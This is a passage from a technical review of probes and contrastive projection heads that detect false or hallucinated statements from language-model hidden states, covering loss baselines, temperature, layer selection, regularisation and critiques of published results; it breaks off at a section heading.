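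Any reported loss should be compared with this figure. Mir reports a validation loss of about 0.33, only slightly below it. The comparison depends on the margin, which Mir gives as 0.2 in the training settings but 0.3 in the definition of the method. At 0.3, the constant head would have a loss of 0.42.

A loss near 0.36 can come from a head that has learned almost nothing or from one that separates most pairs correctly. If the mean similarities of the two classes differ by g, the loss can be as low as ((1 + m − g)/2)², so a head can reach 0.33 with a difference of only 0.05. But squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a head gives every pair a similarity of either 1 or −1, a mistake gives a loss of 4 on a positive pair and 1.44 on a negative one, so an error rate of 12% in each class also gives an average loss of 0.33. A paper should report the distribution of similarities for each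 class alongside the loss, because these two heads can have the same loss.

Class balance also matters if the code averages the loss over all pairs instead of over each class separately. If a fraction q of the pairs is positive, the best constant head then has a loss of q(1 − q)(1 + m)². With 80% positive pairs and m = 0.2, that is 0.23, so a head with a loss of 0.25 would do worse than the best constant head.

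The same calculation works for the other losses. The table assumes equal numbers of positive and negative pairs for the pairwise losses.

| Loss | Same similarity for every pair | Example | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise margin | m²/8 | 0.125 for m = 1 | 0 |
| Triplet | m | 0.2 for m = 0.2 | 0 |
| InfoNCE with K negatives | ln(K + 1) | 5.55 for K = 255 | near 0 at low temperature |
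| Supervised contrastive, batch of B | ln(B − 1) | 5.54 for B = 256 | 4.84 for two equal classes |
| Squared cosine | ((1 + m)/2)² | 0.36 for m = 0.2 | 0 |

The supervised contrastive loss is the easiest to misread. In a balanced batch of 256 statements, each anchor has 127 positives, and all of them appear in the denominator. Even with a perfect head, each positive gets only 1/127 of the total, so the loss cannot fall below ln 127 ≈ 4.84. A perfect head's loss is only 0.70 lower than a constant head's, so a fall from 5.5 to 5.0 is a large improvement.

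### What the settings change

In the squared cosine loss, the margin sets the angle at which the loss stops pushing negative pairs apart. With m = 0 this is a right angle, and a larger m pushes them towards opposite directions. Rescaling to length 1 already prevents all representations from collapsing to zero, which Mir attributes to the margin, and a constant head still has a loss of 0.25 when m = 0. The margin has more effect on which features a head learns. Once a shortcut has moved the negative pairs past the margin, their gradient is zero, so they no longer train the head to find other differences between true and false statements.

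Temperature determines how the push is divided among the negatives. A negative is called hard if it lies close to the anchor and easy if it lies far away. Suppose an anchor has three negatives, with similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The gradients then divide as follows:

| Temperature | Negative at 0.5 | Negative at 0.1 | Negative at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
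| 0.5 | 60.6% | 27.2% | 12.2% |

Wang and Liu showed that as τ approaches zero, the loss becomes a triplet loss with a margin of 0 that uses only the nearest negative, and as τ approaches infinity, it pushes all negatives away equally. In their image experiments, a model trained with the zero-temperature limit learned nothing useful, and one trained with the infinite-temperature limit did clearly worse than one trained at an ordinary temperature. The infinite-temperature loss became competitive when they kept only the hardest negatives for each anchor, which suggests that most of the benefit of a low temperature comes from its emphasis on hard negatives.

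Many papers simply adopt a temperature of 0.07. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), which classifies Nepali memes, takes the value from Khosla and colleagues and notes that lower temperatures can make training unstable. There is little reason to expect a temperature chosen for photographs to suit true and false statements. Wang and Liu found that 0.07 spread the images of a standard dataset almost evenly, while 0.2 kept similar images in clusters. Their data had no labels, so a low temperature also pushed apart images of the same kind. With labelled statements, this happens only when a label is wrong. A true answer that a grader has marked false will sit among the true ones and be the hardest negative for many of them. At a temperature of 0.07, it can receive nearly all of the repulsion, so automatically graded data probably need a higher temperature than carefully checked pairs.

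A larger batch supplies more negatives, and Khosla and colleagues cite several studies in which this improved results. But in the supervised contrastive loss it also adds positives to the denominator, and *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that this shrinks the gradient from a hard negative. The effect is large when there are only two labels. Suppose a false statement is exactly as similar to the anchor as the positives are, and all other negatives are far away. The false statement makes up 1/2 of the denominator with one positive, as in InfoNCE, but only 1/128 with 127 positives, so its effect on this anchor is 64 times smaller. A simple remedy is to use a small, fixed number of positives for each anchor. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* samples fixed numbers of positives and negatives, though it doesn't present this as a remedy.

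The composition of the batch can matter as much as its size. In a dataset of minimal pairs, the most informative negative for "The French Revolution began in 1789" is the same sentence with 1812. If a researcher draws 256 statements at random from 3,000 such pairs, a statement's partner is in the batch only about 4% of the time. The nearest negative is then usually about something else, so the loss separates statements by topic and wording as well as by truth. Sampling whole pairs instead of single statements solves this. Choosing negatives carefully matters most for the triplet loss, because each triplet contains only one, and Khosla and colleagues note that it nearly always requires deliberately searching for hard negatives.

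### Variants used on language-model activations

Several methods adapt these losses to a language model's internal activations, some to detect false answers and others to change what the model writes. The published formulas don't always have the effect described in the text.

*Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes SPACE, which belongs to the second group. SPACE looks for attention heads that respond both to factual accuracy and to faithfulness to the given context. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer of the language model that combine information across tokens, and they are unrelated to projection heads. The method runs the model on questions with correct and incorrect answers, trains probes on each attention head, selects the heads whose probes do well on both tasks, and adds a learned vector to their output.

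The probes use a pair loss that is an ordinary cross-entropy on inner products:

−[ y ln σ(f(x₁)·f(x₂)) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(f(x₁)·f(x₂))) ]

Here f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the two feature vectors, y is the pair's label and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the inner product is the predicted probability minus y. The loss has no margin or temperature. Unless the vectors' length is fixed, training can keep lowering the loss by lengthening them, even when their directions no longer change. On balanced pairs, a constant probe has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

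SPACE adds a term meant to keep the probes at right angles to one another, so that each captures something different. The term is the sum of σ(θᵢ·θⱼ) over all pairs of probe directions. But σ keeps falling as the inner product becomes more negative. For directions of length 1, a pair at right angles contributes 0.5 and an opposite pair 0.27, so minimising the term pushes probes towards opposite directions, where they measure the same thing with the sign reversed. Using the squared inner product instead would put the minimum at a right angle.

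A later step uses a margin loss with hard negatives:

max(0, ‖f(x) − d‖² − maxⱼ ‖f(x) − f(xⱼ⁻)‖² + margin)

Here d is a target direction and xⱼ⁻ are the negatives. Wang and colleagues say the middle term picks the negative closest to x, but the printed formula takes the maximum distance, which picks the farthest and easiest negative. For example, if the squared distance is 0.5 to the target and 0.3 and 2.0 to two negatives, and the margin is 0.5, the printed formula gives a loss of zero even though one negative is closer than the target. Using the minimum would give 0.7. The code may differ from the formula, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should use the minimum.

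On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, SPACE raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score on TruthfulQA from 57.6 to 67.1. Performance fell when Wang and colleagues removed the contrastive and orthogonality terms, but they don't compare the pair loss with a plain classification loss on the same probes. The results therefore show that the whole procedure improves the model's answers, but give little evidence about which loss to choose.

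TruthX, a method from 2024, also changes the model's output. *Lower Layers Matter* (2024) describes it as using two encoders, one for meaning and one for truthfulness, and refining the representations with contrastive learning. The separate space for meaning is a sensible precaution because it can capture topic and wording that might otherwise end up in the truth space, but it doesn't guarantee that the truth space contains only truth. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, TruthX affected more than factual accuracy. It raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's TruthfulQA score from 57.6 to 63.6 but cut its score on a test of understanding the relations between parts of a text from 17.4 to 5.8.

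In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a detector called the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). They train a single vector, with no projection head or pairwise loss, and add it to the hidden states of every token at one early or middle layer. This shifts true and false answers equally, so it cannot separate them at that layer. The separation arises because the later layers process the shifted states nonlinearly.

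At the final layer, TSV compares the last token's hidden state with two prototypes, one vector for truthful answers and one for hallucinated ones. If t and f are the similarities to the two prototypes, then

P(truthful) = e^(κt) / (e^(κt) + e^(κf))

Training minimises the cross-entropy of this probability. The formula is InfoNCE with prototypes in place of statements and a temperature of 1/κ. Park and colleagues tried κ from 0.1 to 100 and chose 10, a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the probability is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. The method starts from 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. It then assigns labels to unlabelled answers, keeps the 128 answers with the highest-confidence labels and trains again.

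In an ablation on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.52 with prototypes alone, 0.81 with the vector and 0.84 after the second round of training. The prototypes start as random vectors, and each training step keeps 99% of the old prototype. If the 32 labelled answers fit in one batch, as the stated batch size of 128 implies, the first round has only 20 steps and leaves the prototypes mostly random. The 0.52 is therefore the score of nearly random prototypes, and it doesn't show that the unmodified hidden states lack the information or that the vector accounts for nearly all of the performance.

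Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applied the supervised contrastive loss to sentence embeddings from BERT, an older model that had not written the text. They trained a two-layer network with 128 outputs for 1,000 epochs at a batch size of 256, then passed its output to a second network that links similar sentences. The contrastive step raised average recall across the four classes from 0.51 to 0.82 on the training data, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on the validation data. When they instead classified each new sentence by its five nearest neighbours in the contrastive space, recall was 0.24, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

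Most of what this network learned about the training sentences did not carry over to new ones, even though the split was lenient enough to allow statements about the same question on both sides. The labels also did not isolate truth, since three of the four classes contained true statements and differed only in whether Llama 2 wrote them with a source text, wrote them without one, or did not write them. A head can separate these three classes only by using differences in how the text was produced.

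### Why the stronger cue wins

If two features both predict the label, a head will rely more on the one that separates the classes better. A constructed example shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose each statement has two features. The truth feature averages +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. The surface feature averages +2 or −2 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Both have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear head with one output computes a weighted sum of the two features. Because the features vary independently within each class, the head separates negative pairs most, relative to positive pairs, when each feature's weight is its class mean divided by its variance within the class.

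- For the truth feature, this is 0.5/1 = 0.5.
- For the surface feature, the 5% of exceptions lower the class mean to 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 and raise the variance to 1.76, so the weight is 1.8/1.76 = 1.02.

The AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. This probability is 99.8% if the surface feature agrees with the label in both statements, 62% if it agrees in only one, and 1% if it agrees in neither. In training, these cases make up 90.25%, 9.5% and 0.25% of the comparisons. Changing how often the surface feature agrees with the label changes only these proportions.

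| Surface feature agrees with the label | AUROC of the trained direction | AUROC of the truth feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time, as in training | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 50% of the time | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 5% of the time | 0.07 | 0.76 |

The surface feature alone would reach an AUROC of 0.95 in training, so the truth feature adds about 0.01. A held-out sample from the same dataset would also give 0.96, so it would not show that the head relies mostly on the surface feature. If a researcher had balanced the surface feature beforehand, the best direction would have used only the truth feature and scored 0.76. A lower AUROC after balancing a dataset can therefore indicate that the head has improved.

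The bias is present from the first steps of training. With SPACE's pair loss, balanced pairs and small starting weights, the noise in the two features cancels on average, so each update moves their weights in proportion to their class means, 0.5 and 1.8. The surface feature's weight therefore grows 3.6 times as fast as the other feature's.

A nonlinear head would not solve the problem. The best possible classifier for these data, linear or not, limits the surface feature's influence to odds of 19 to 1, because that feature is wrong 5% of the time. When the surface feature of a true statement clearly points to "false", the truth feature has to exceed 2.94 to outweigh it. That is more than two standard deviations above its average for true statements and happens in about 0.7% of cases. Following the surface feature is therefore the right decision on the training data, and a loss that only improves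 the fit to the labels will not change that.

In contrastive learning, "feature suppression" means that a model loses a useful feature in favour of another. Robinson, Sun and colleagues studied this, mainly on images, in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?* (2021). They found that harder pairs improved how well a model represented some features but suppressed others that it had represented well before. Hard negatives therefore don't always prevent shortcuts. In the example above, the hardest pairs would be the exceptions, where the surface feature doesn't match the label, and emphasising them would help. But a researcher doesn't normally know which feature the model will learn from the hardest pairs. Robinson and colleagues proposed altering the vectors during training to remove the features that the model currently uses to tell pairs apart, which forces it to use others.

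The loss alone cannot determine which feature a head learns. In Wang and Liu's illustration, swapping the positions of two images, together with their altered copies, leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, although one arrangement groups similar images and the other does not. Labels remove some of this ambiguity, but they do not determine which of two features the head uses when both predict the label.

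In *Which Features Are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Xue, Joshi and colleagues analyse suppression mathematically and trace it largely to gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions first. When training uses labels, the same tendency can erase differences between subgroups within a class, which for a truth head might be affirmative and negated statements. For suppression without labels, one remedy they recommend is more output dimensions, so that the head can represent a weaker feature alongside a stronger one. But a head with two outputs could already represent both features of the example separately, and its similarities would still follow the surface feature wherever the training labels rewarded that.

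## Choosing layers and head size, and comparing with a linear probe

The choice of tokens and layers limits what a head can learn, because the hidden states taken from them are its only input. A larger head can draw more complicated boundaries between true and false statements, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small dataset. To find out whether the extra size helps, researchers compare the head with a linear probe, usually a logistic regression, trained on the same hidden states.

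Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) made a large comparison of this kind in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets: 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, 20,000 dialogue responses from HaluEval and 5,848 responses from FaithDial, a set of conversations whose replies should stick to a given source. All the text is prewritten, with factual and hallucinated responses to the same prompts. Unless noted otherwise, their results below are AUROC values averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

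### Which tokens

The final token is a reasonable default for short statements, and Lee and colleagues use it throughout. For longer answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu average over the tokens of the response and leave out the prompt. Leaving it out matters when a true and a false answer share a prompt, because the prompt's hidden states are identical in both texts. If the prompt has 40 tokens and each answer has 10, averaging over all 50 tokens shrinks the difference between the two answers to a fifth.

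Averaging hidden states over the whole text can also reveal its length. If every text starts with the same marker, whose hidden state never changes, that state has a weight of 1/n in the average for a text of n tokens. The average therefore depends on n, and a head can use this to tell the classes apart if one class has longer texts.

A head can instead learn how much weight to give each token, as the attention-pooling probe in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) does. This may help when the error is in a single name or date, but it adds parameters. Mir's "attention-weighted pooling" is a plain average over the real tokens, because the formula gives each of them a weight of 1 and padding a weight of 0.

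### Which layers

Lee and colleagues trained the same regularised logistic regression on different layers:

| Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through the model | 0.910 |
| Random | 0.918 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.934 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| All layers, predictions averaged | 0.944 |
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation, predictions averaged | 0.954 |

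The best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama, between 14 and 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. The best layer also depends on the task. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) chose layer 22 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinated names and dates in running text.

Shortcuts for finding the layer don't work very well. Lee and colleagues ranked layers by Cohen's d and averaged the top five, which gave 0.943, hardly better than taking the middle layer. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) chose layers where the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated tokens differed most in direction. A random set of layers was better at finding where a hallucination begins (F1 of 0.44 against 0.35 with the simplest network), though they tried only one random set. Liang and Wang used Bayesian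 optimisation, which tests a few layers and predicts which to try next, and stopped after eight. With about 30 layers to choose from, it is simpler to try them all. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to score every layer on 5,000 examples with logistic regression.

Their own method, LayerMix, works in three steps:

1. Score each layer by cross-validation on the training data.
2. Train a separate logistic regression on each of the five best layers.
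3. Average the five predicted probabilities.

The selected layers usually lie next to each other. LayerMix gains 0.013 over the middle layer but only 0.002 over the best single layer, so it is useful mainly because it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance.

### One shared head or one per layer

Mir trains a single head for all layers. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* instead uses separate probes for the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer, and combines their predictions with a logistic regression.

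A head shared across layers trains on more vectors. GPT-2, Mir's language model, has 12 layers, so with the input vectors there are 13 vectors per statement, or 10,400 for 800 statements. But there are still only 800 labels, and the vectors from one statement resemble each other. The shared head also needs one set of weights that suits every layer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that offers some support for the idea that one set can. The layers may share one space because each layer adds to the previous layer's vector rather than replacing it.

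A researcher who wants to compare the head's outputs across layers needs to use the same head for all of them, because separately trained heads have unrelated output coordinates. If the aim is only to classify statements, separate heads avoid the problem with sharing.

### How choosing the best layer inflates the score

Suppose the hidden states contain no information about truth, and a researcher tests 32 layers on 100 true and 100 false statements. The AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 0.58 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the best score is inflated by less than this. But searching over pooling methods, head sizes and random seeds on the same test data increases the inflation.

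Nested cross-validation keeps the search away from the test data:

1. Split the facts into five groups, called folds, with all versions of a fact in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. Split the other four again and use this inner split to compare layers, pooling methods and other settings.
3. Train the winning combination on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until each fold has served as the test fold, then average the five scores.

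The average over the test folds estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the search. With 32 layers, five inner splits and five test folds, this takes 800 training runs with all other settings fixed. These runs take a few minutes with logistic regression but can take much longer with a two-layer head, which tempts researchers to skip the inner split.

LayerMix chooses its layers inside the training folds. When Lee and colleagues reran it with a stricter nested procedure, the estimates changed by up to 0.010. That is five times the 0.002 difference between LayerMix and the best single layer, but it is small compared with the gap to chance, and Lee and colleagues call it negligible.

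A more serious weakness is that the folds may split answers to the same question between training and test data. Lee and colleagues describe the folds as stratified, meaning that each has the same balance of labels, but don't mention keeping answers to the same question together. Their TruthfulQA data average five answers per question, so if the folds are random, almost every test answer has another answer to the same question in the training data, and a probe could score well by recognising a paraphrase. This might help explain why Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, reaches 0.908 on TruthfulQA in their experiments but averaged only 0.706 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's, although the training data and models differed too.

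### Linear or two-layer head

A linear head multiplies its input by one weight matrix. A two-layer head multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Mir's training settings give two such heads, one for hidden states with 768 numbers and one for sentence embeddings with 384. Each has 1,024 intermediate units and 512 outputs. (The definition of the method gives 256 outputs instead.)

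| Head | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 768 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 512 | 1,310,720 |
| Sentence embeddings | 384 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 512 | 917,504 |
| Both | | 2,228,224 |

Mir trained them on 800 statements, so there were about 2,800 weights per statement. A linear probe on the same hidden states has 768 weights and a constant.

Even the linear probe could almost certainly fit random labels perfectly on 800 statements with 768 numbers each, so the count doesn't prove that the larger heads overfit. For vectors in general position, the chance of a perfect fit to random labels stays above one half until there are about 1,540 statements. We therefore can't judge either kind of head by its results on the training data. The relevant questions are how strongly the training procedure discourages arbitrary fits and how well the head performs on new facts.

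### Normalisation and regularisation

Before training, Lee and colleagues standardise each number in a hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data only. Without standardisation, a number with a large range would need only a small weight to influence the result, so regularisation would favour it for no good reason.

Whitening also removes the correlations between the numbers, so that the data vary equally in every direction. This magnifies directions that contain little but noise. In their experiments, whitening lowered the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790.

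Regularisation penalises large weights. In the usual convention, L2-regularised logistic regression minimises

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of the classification losses)

A small C means strong regularisation. Lee and colleagues use C = 0.001, which they found best on all three datasets. The same value won't suit every study, because the second term grows with the number of statements, so it is better to choose C again in the inner split. With 800 training statements, the penalty counts about four times as much relative to the data as it does with the roughly 3,300 in their TruthfulQA training folds.

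It is unclear how much regularisation helped. On instruction-tuned models, lowering C from 1 to 0.001 raised the AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. For the base models, Lee and colleagues give the unregularised result as 0.928 in one table and 0.950 in another, so the benefit for these models is either 0.024 or almost nothing.

Neural heads use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each training step. Mir sets the decay to 10⁻⁵ and the learning rate to at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the standard implementation of the AdamW optimiser, each step then shrinks a weight by at most 5 parts in 10 billion. Ten passes through 800 statements in batches of four make 2,000 steps, so the total shrinkage is at most one millionth. In practice, only dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the intermediate units at each step, and the short training limit how closely these heads fit the training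 data.

### What a linear probe picks up

Lee and colleagues also asked what kind of difference the probes use. They subtract the average hidden state of the factual responses from that of the hallucinated ones to get a vector δ, the mean shift. Projecting a hidden state onto δ gives a score without further training.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
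| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 intermediate units | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |
| Linear probe after removing δ | 0.499 |

A linear probe can beat δ because it can also cancel noise. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average in one feature and not at all in a second. Within each class, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The first feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.8 times the second feature removes much of the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.88.

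Linear discriminant analysis computes these corrections from the correlations between all the numbers in the hidden state. With 4,096 numbers, there are more than 8 million variances and correlations to estimate from a few thousand statements, so most estimates are poor. Shrinkage pulls them towards a simpler pattern and closes 73% of the gap between δ and logistic regression ((0.920 − 0.834)/(0.952 − 0.834)). Lee and colleagues conclude that noisy estimates are mostly what limits complicated heads, and that there is little nonlinear structure for them to find.

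The neural network's results support them. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the network has about a million parameters and the logistic regression has about 4,000, yet their results differ by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations. This also suggests that SAPLMA, another small neural network, reached only 0.919 because of how it was trained, not because it is nonlinear.

Their phrase for the mean shift, "overwhelmingly dominated", is too strong, because a good part of the separation comes from the corrections. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.834 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.4, and 0.952 to about 2.4.

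Lee and colleagues also tested published detectors on the same hidden states. TSV, which starts from only a few dozen labels, scored 0.710, but it was designed for answers that the model wrote itself and was tested here outside that setting. The cross-layer method by Suresh and colleagues came closer, at 0.928. It reduces each layer's hidden state to 128 numbers, treats the layers as a sequence and uses a small transformer to select among them. Lee and colleagues report that the official code trains it with a supervised contrastive loss, although Suresh and colleagues describe an ordinary classification loss. The contrastive loss makes it the method in the comparison most similar to a contrastive head. It had slightly less training data than Lee and colleagues' own method, because they used three folds for it and five for theirs.

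They also built twelve alternatives, and the eleven they could test within a dataset scored between 0.680 and 0.890. At least one of those results looks wrong. Joining the hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model gives 0.870, yet the same layers score 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934 separately. A linear probe on the joined vector could match the best single layer by ignoring the other two, so a fitting problem seems more likely than a lack of information.

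### Does the mean shift reflect truth or an artefact?

Lee and colleagues give five reasons to think the mean shift is a genuine sign of hallucination, but most of them would hold equally well if the shift were an artefact.

Word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial, and removing the effect of length changes the probe's result by at most 0.003. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the probe's result. It doesn't rule out hedging, word choice or negation, which Namjoo and colleagues found to be the main cue in TruthfulQA answers. Lee and colleagues did not train a classifier on the words themselves.

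Lee and colleagues added multiples of δ to the hidden states at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the model gave the correct TruthfulQA option the highest probability. This share changed by 0.058 between the two ends of the range of multiples. It was above the results for all ten random directions at one end and below them at the other. The direction therefore affects the model's choices, which a length or random-label check could not show. But the test uses the same kind of answers as the training data, so if correct answers contain more negations, a direction that makes negations more probable will also raise the score. The weights of the logistic regression detect hallucinations much better than δ, but they had almost no effect when added in the same way. The change in the model's choices therefore doesn't simply reflect what the full probe detects.

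The description also contains a sign error. δ points from factual to hallucinated, so adding a positive multiple of it should move the model towards hallucination, but they say it moves the model away. They may have reversed δ in the code. They call the experiment a pilot on one model and one dataset.

**Random labels.** With shuffled labels, the AUROC is 0.500, so the test procedure doesn't produce high scores when the labels carry no information. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any artefact, so a probe that relied entirely on negation would give the same result.

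The pattern appears in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but all three processed the same texts, so an artefact in the texts would also appear in all three.

**Removal.** Removing δ from the training data lowers the AUROC to 0.499. The AUROC would fall to about 0.5 whatever the labels meant, even if they marked long and short sentences, because removing δ makes the averages of the two classes equal. Logistic regression then cannot reduce its loss by giving any feature a nonzero weight, so it learns nothing. In the two-feature example above, removing the informative feature also leaves an AUROC of 0.5, even though the remaining feature had helped cancel noise.

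Their transfer results give more reason for doubt. The mean shifts from different datasets are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, while random directions in a space this large would average about 0.01. Even after training with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, a probe for Mistral-7B averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

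Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA by question category and find a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the directions from the two halves. But both halves share a writing style, so an artefact of TruthfulQA would also produce similar directions. Their explanation is somewhat plausible for FaithDial, where the label marks agreement with a source rather than truth in general. There is no reason to expect a head trained on that label to find the same direction as one trained on misconceptions.

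A second pilot is harder to explain. It also uses TruthfulQA questions, but with answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 447 factual and 370 hallucinated. The probe reaches 0.943 on prewritten pairs. The mean shift δ from those pairs scores 0.477 on the generated answers, about one standard error below 0.5, and its cosine similarity to the mean shift of the generated answers is −0.095. If δ represented the truth of an answer, it should have kept some of its accuracy. Lee and colleagues treat this as a limit of their setting and claim nothing about free generation. Their work is therefore strong evidence that simple probes suffice for prewritten pairs, but it only weakly supports the claim that those probes detect truth.

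### Evidence for larger or cross-layer heads

The strongest claims for nonlinear heads come from detection in running text, where a head scores each token. Liang and Wang compared a linear probe with a small neural network on four datasets:

| Dataset | AUROC, linear | AUROC, network | Recall, linear | Recall, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
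| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

Recall here is the share of hallucinated tokens the detector finds when it wrongly flags 10% of the other tokens. The network does better on three of the four datasets by AUROC and on all four by recall. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the different task.

Liang and Wang's numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. For every probe, they report an accuracy identical to the AUROC to four decimals. The two measures would not normally match, so one column is probably a copy of the other. If the values really are accuracies, they are weak evidence that the probes work, because hallucinated tokens are rare and a detector that never flags anything would also be accurate. The network's recall is only slightly higher than the linear probe's, except on TriviaQA.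 Its value there, 0.6891, is identical to the linear probe's on LongFact, which may be a coincidence or another copying error.

Gupta and Buscaldi also worked with individual tokens and found no consistent benefit from larger heads. They trained detectors to find the first token of a hallucination in text by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A network that processed each token separately had an AUROC of 0.900, and one built on the language model BERT had 0.895. The BERT-based network had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve, which is better suited to rare events (0.362 against 0.330). On text by Mistral-7B, it did much worse on that measure (0.043 against 0.172), though the test set had only 57 such tokens. They didn't include a linear probe, so their results only compare small networks with large ones.

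For whole answers, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, changed the input instead of enlarging the head. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from other tokens and a feed-forward step adds information stored in the model's weights. Their score estimates which of the two dominates:

1. For each token, record how much attention it gives to the other tokens.
2. Measure how far the layer's change to the hidden state points towards the hidden state of each of those tokens.
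3. Convert both lists into proportions and compute how much they differ. A small difference suggests that attention drives the change, and a large one suggests the feed-forward step.

Averaging over the tokens leaves one number per layer, about 30 to 40 in total. A small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters makes a prediction from these numbers. Across three models and four datasets, it scored higher than SAPLMA in ten of twelve comparisons. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 on TriviaQA. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, the network scored about 0.025 higher.

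This result, from a network far smaller than most projection heads, is evidence that information from many layers can help. But Zhang and colleagues don't list a regularised logistic regression on hidden states among their baselines. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, such a regression beat SAPLMA by 0.033, more than the ICR Probe's average lead. Lee and colleagues report only 0.578 for the ICR Probe, but they tested it on prewritten pairs, which it wasn't designed for. Neither study settles whether the ICR Probe or logistic regression is better on a model's own answers.

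Suresh and colleagues did test on such answers. With one answer per prompt, their cross-layer method beat a linear probe on the last layer for all five models, by 0.001 to 0.025. The last layer is a weak baseline, since moving to the middle layer gained 0.023 in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Suresh and colleagues also claim that their method beats probes on other layers when the prompts come from outside the training domain. This claim is more interesting, because a larger head's advantage is most in doubt there.

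### What a contrastive head has to beat

The first comparison is with regularised logistic regression on the same inputs, including any sentence embedding the head receives. The head and the regression need the same folds and an equally careful search for the layer and regularisation strength. If the head uses several layers, the baseline should average predictions from several layers, as LayerMix does.

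For very small datasets, the baseline should be simpler still. With up to 200 labelled examples, Lee and colleagues got better results from partial least squares than from logistic regression on the full hidden state. Partial least squares reduces the hidden state to a few directions along which it varies with the label. Logistic regression was better from 500 examples on.

A contrastive head may beat logistic regression because it is larger, rather than because of the contrastive loss. Training a head of the same size with an ordinary classification loss separates the two effects. A text-only baseline is also necessary, since a contrastive head may win only by using the wording more effectively.

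A projection head's lead over a linear probe has to be larger than the noise. With 100 true and 100 false test statements, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a lead of 0.01 over logistic regression could easily be luck. Resampling the test facts many times and computing the difference between the two methods each time gives a better estimate of the uncertainty in the lead, because both methods are scored on the same easy and hard statements. Neural heads also need several training runs with different random seeds. The lead should then hold on a topic left out of training and, if the head is meant to monitor a model, on answers that model wrote.

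A head that performs only as well as logistic regression can still be useful if the application needs a vector rather than just a score, for example to group similar errors or to track a statement's representation across layers.

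## A worked case: Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics

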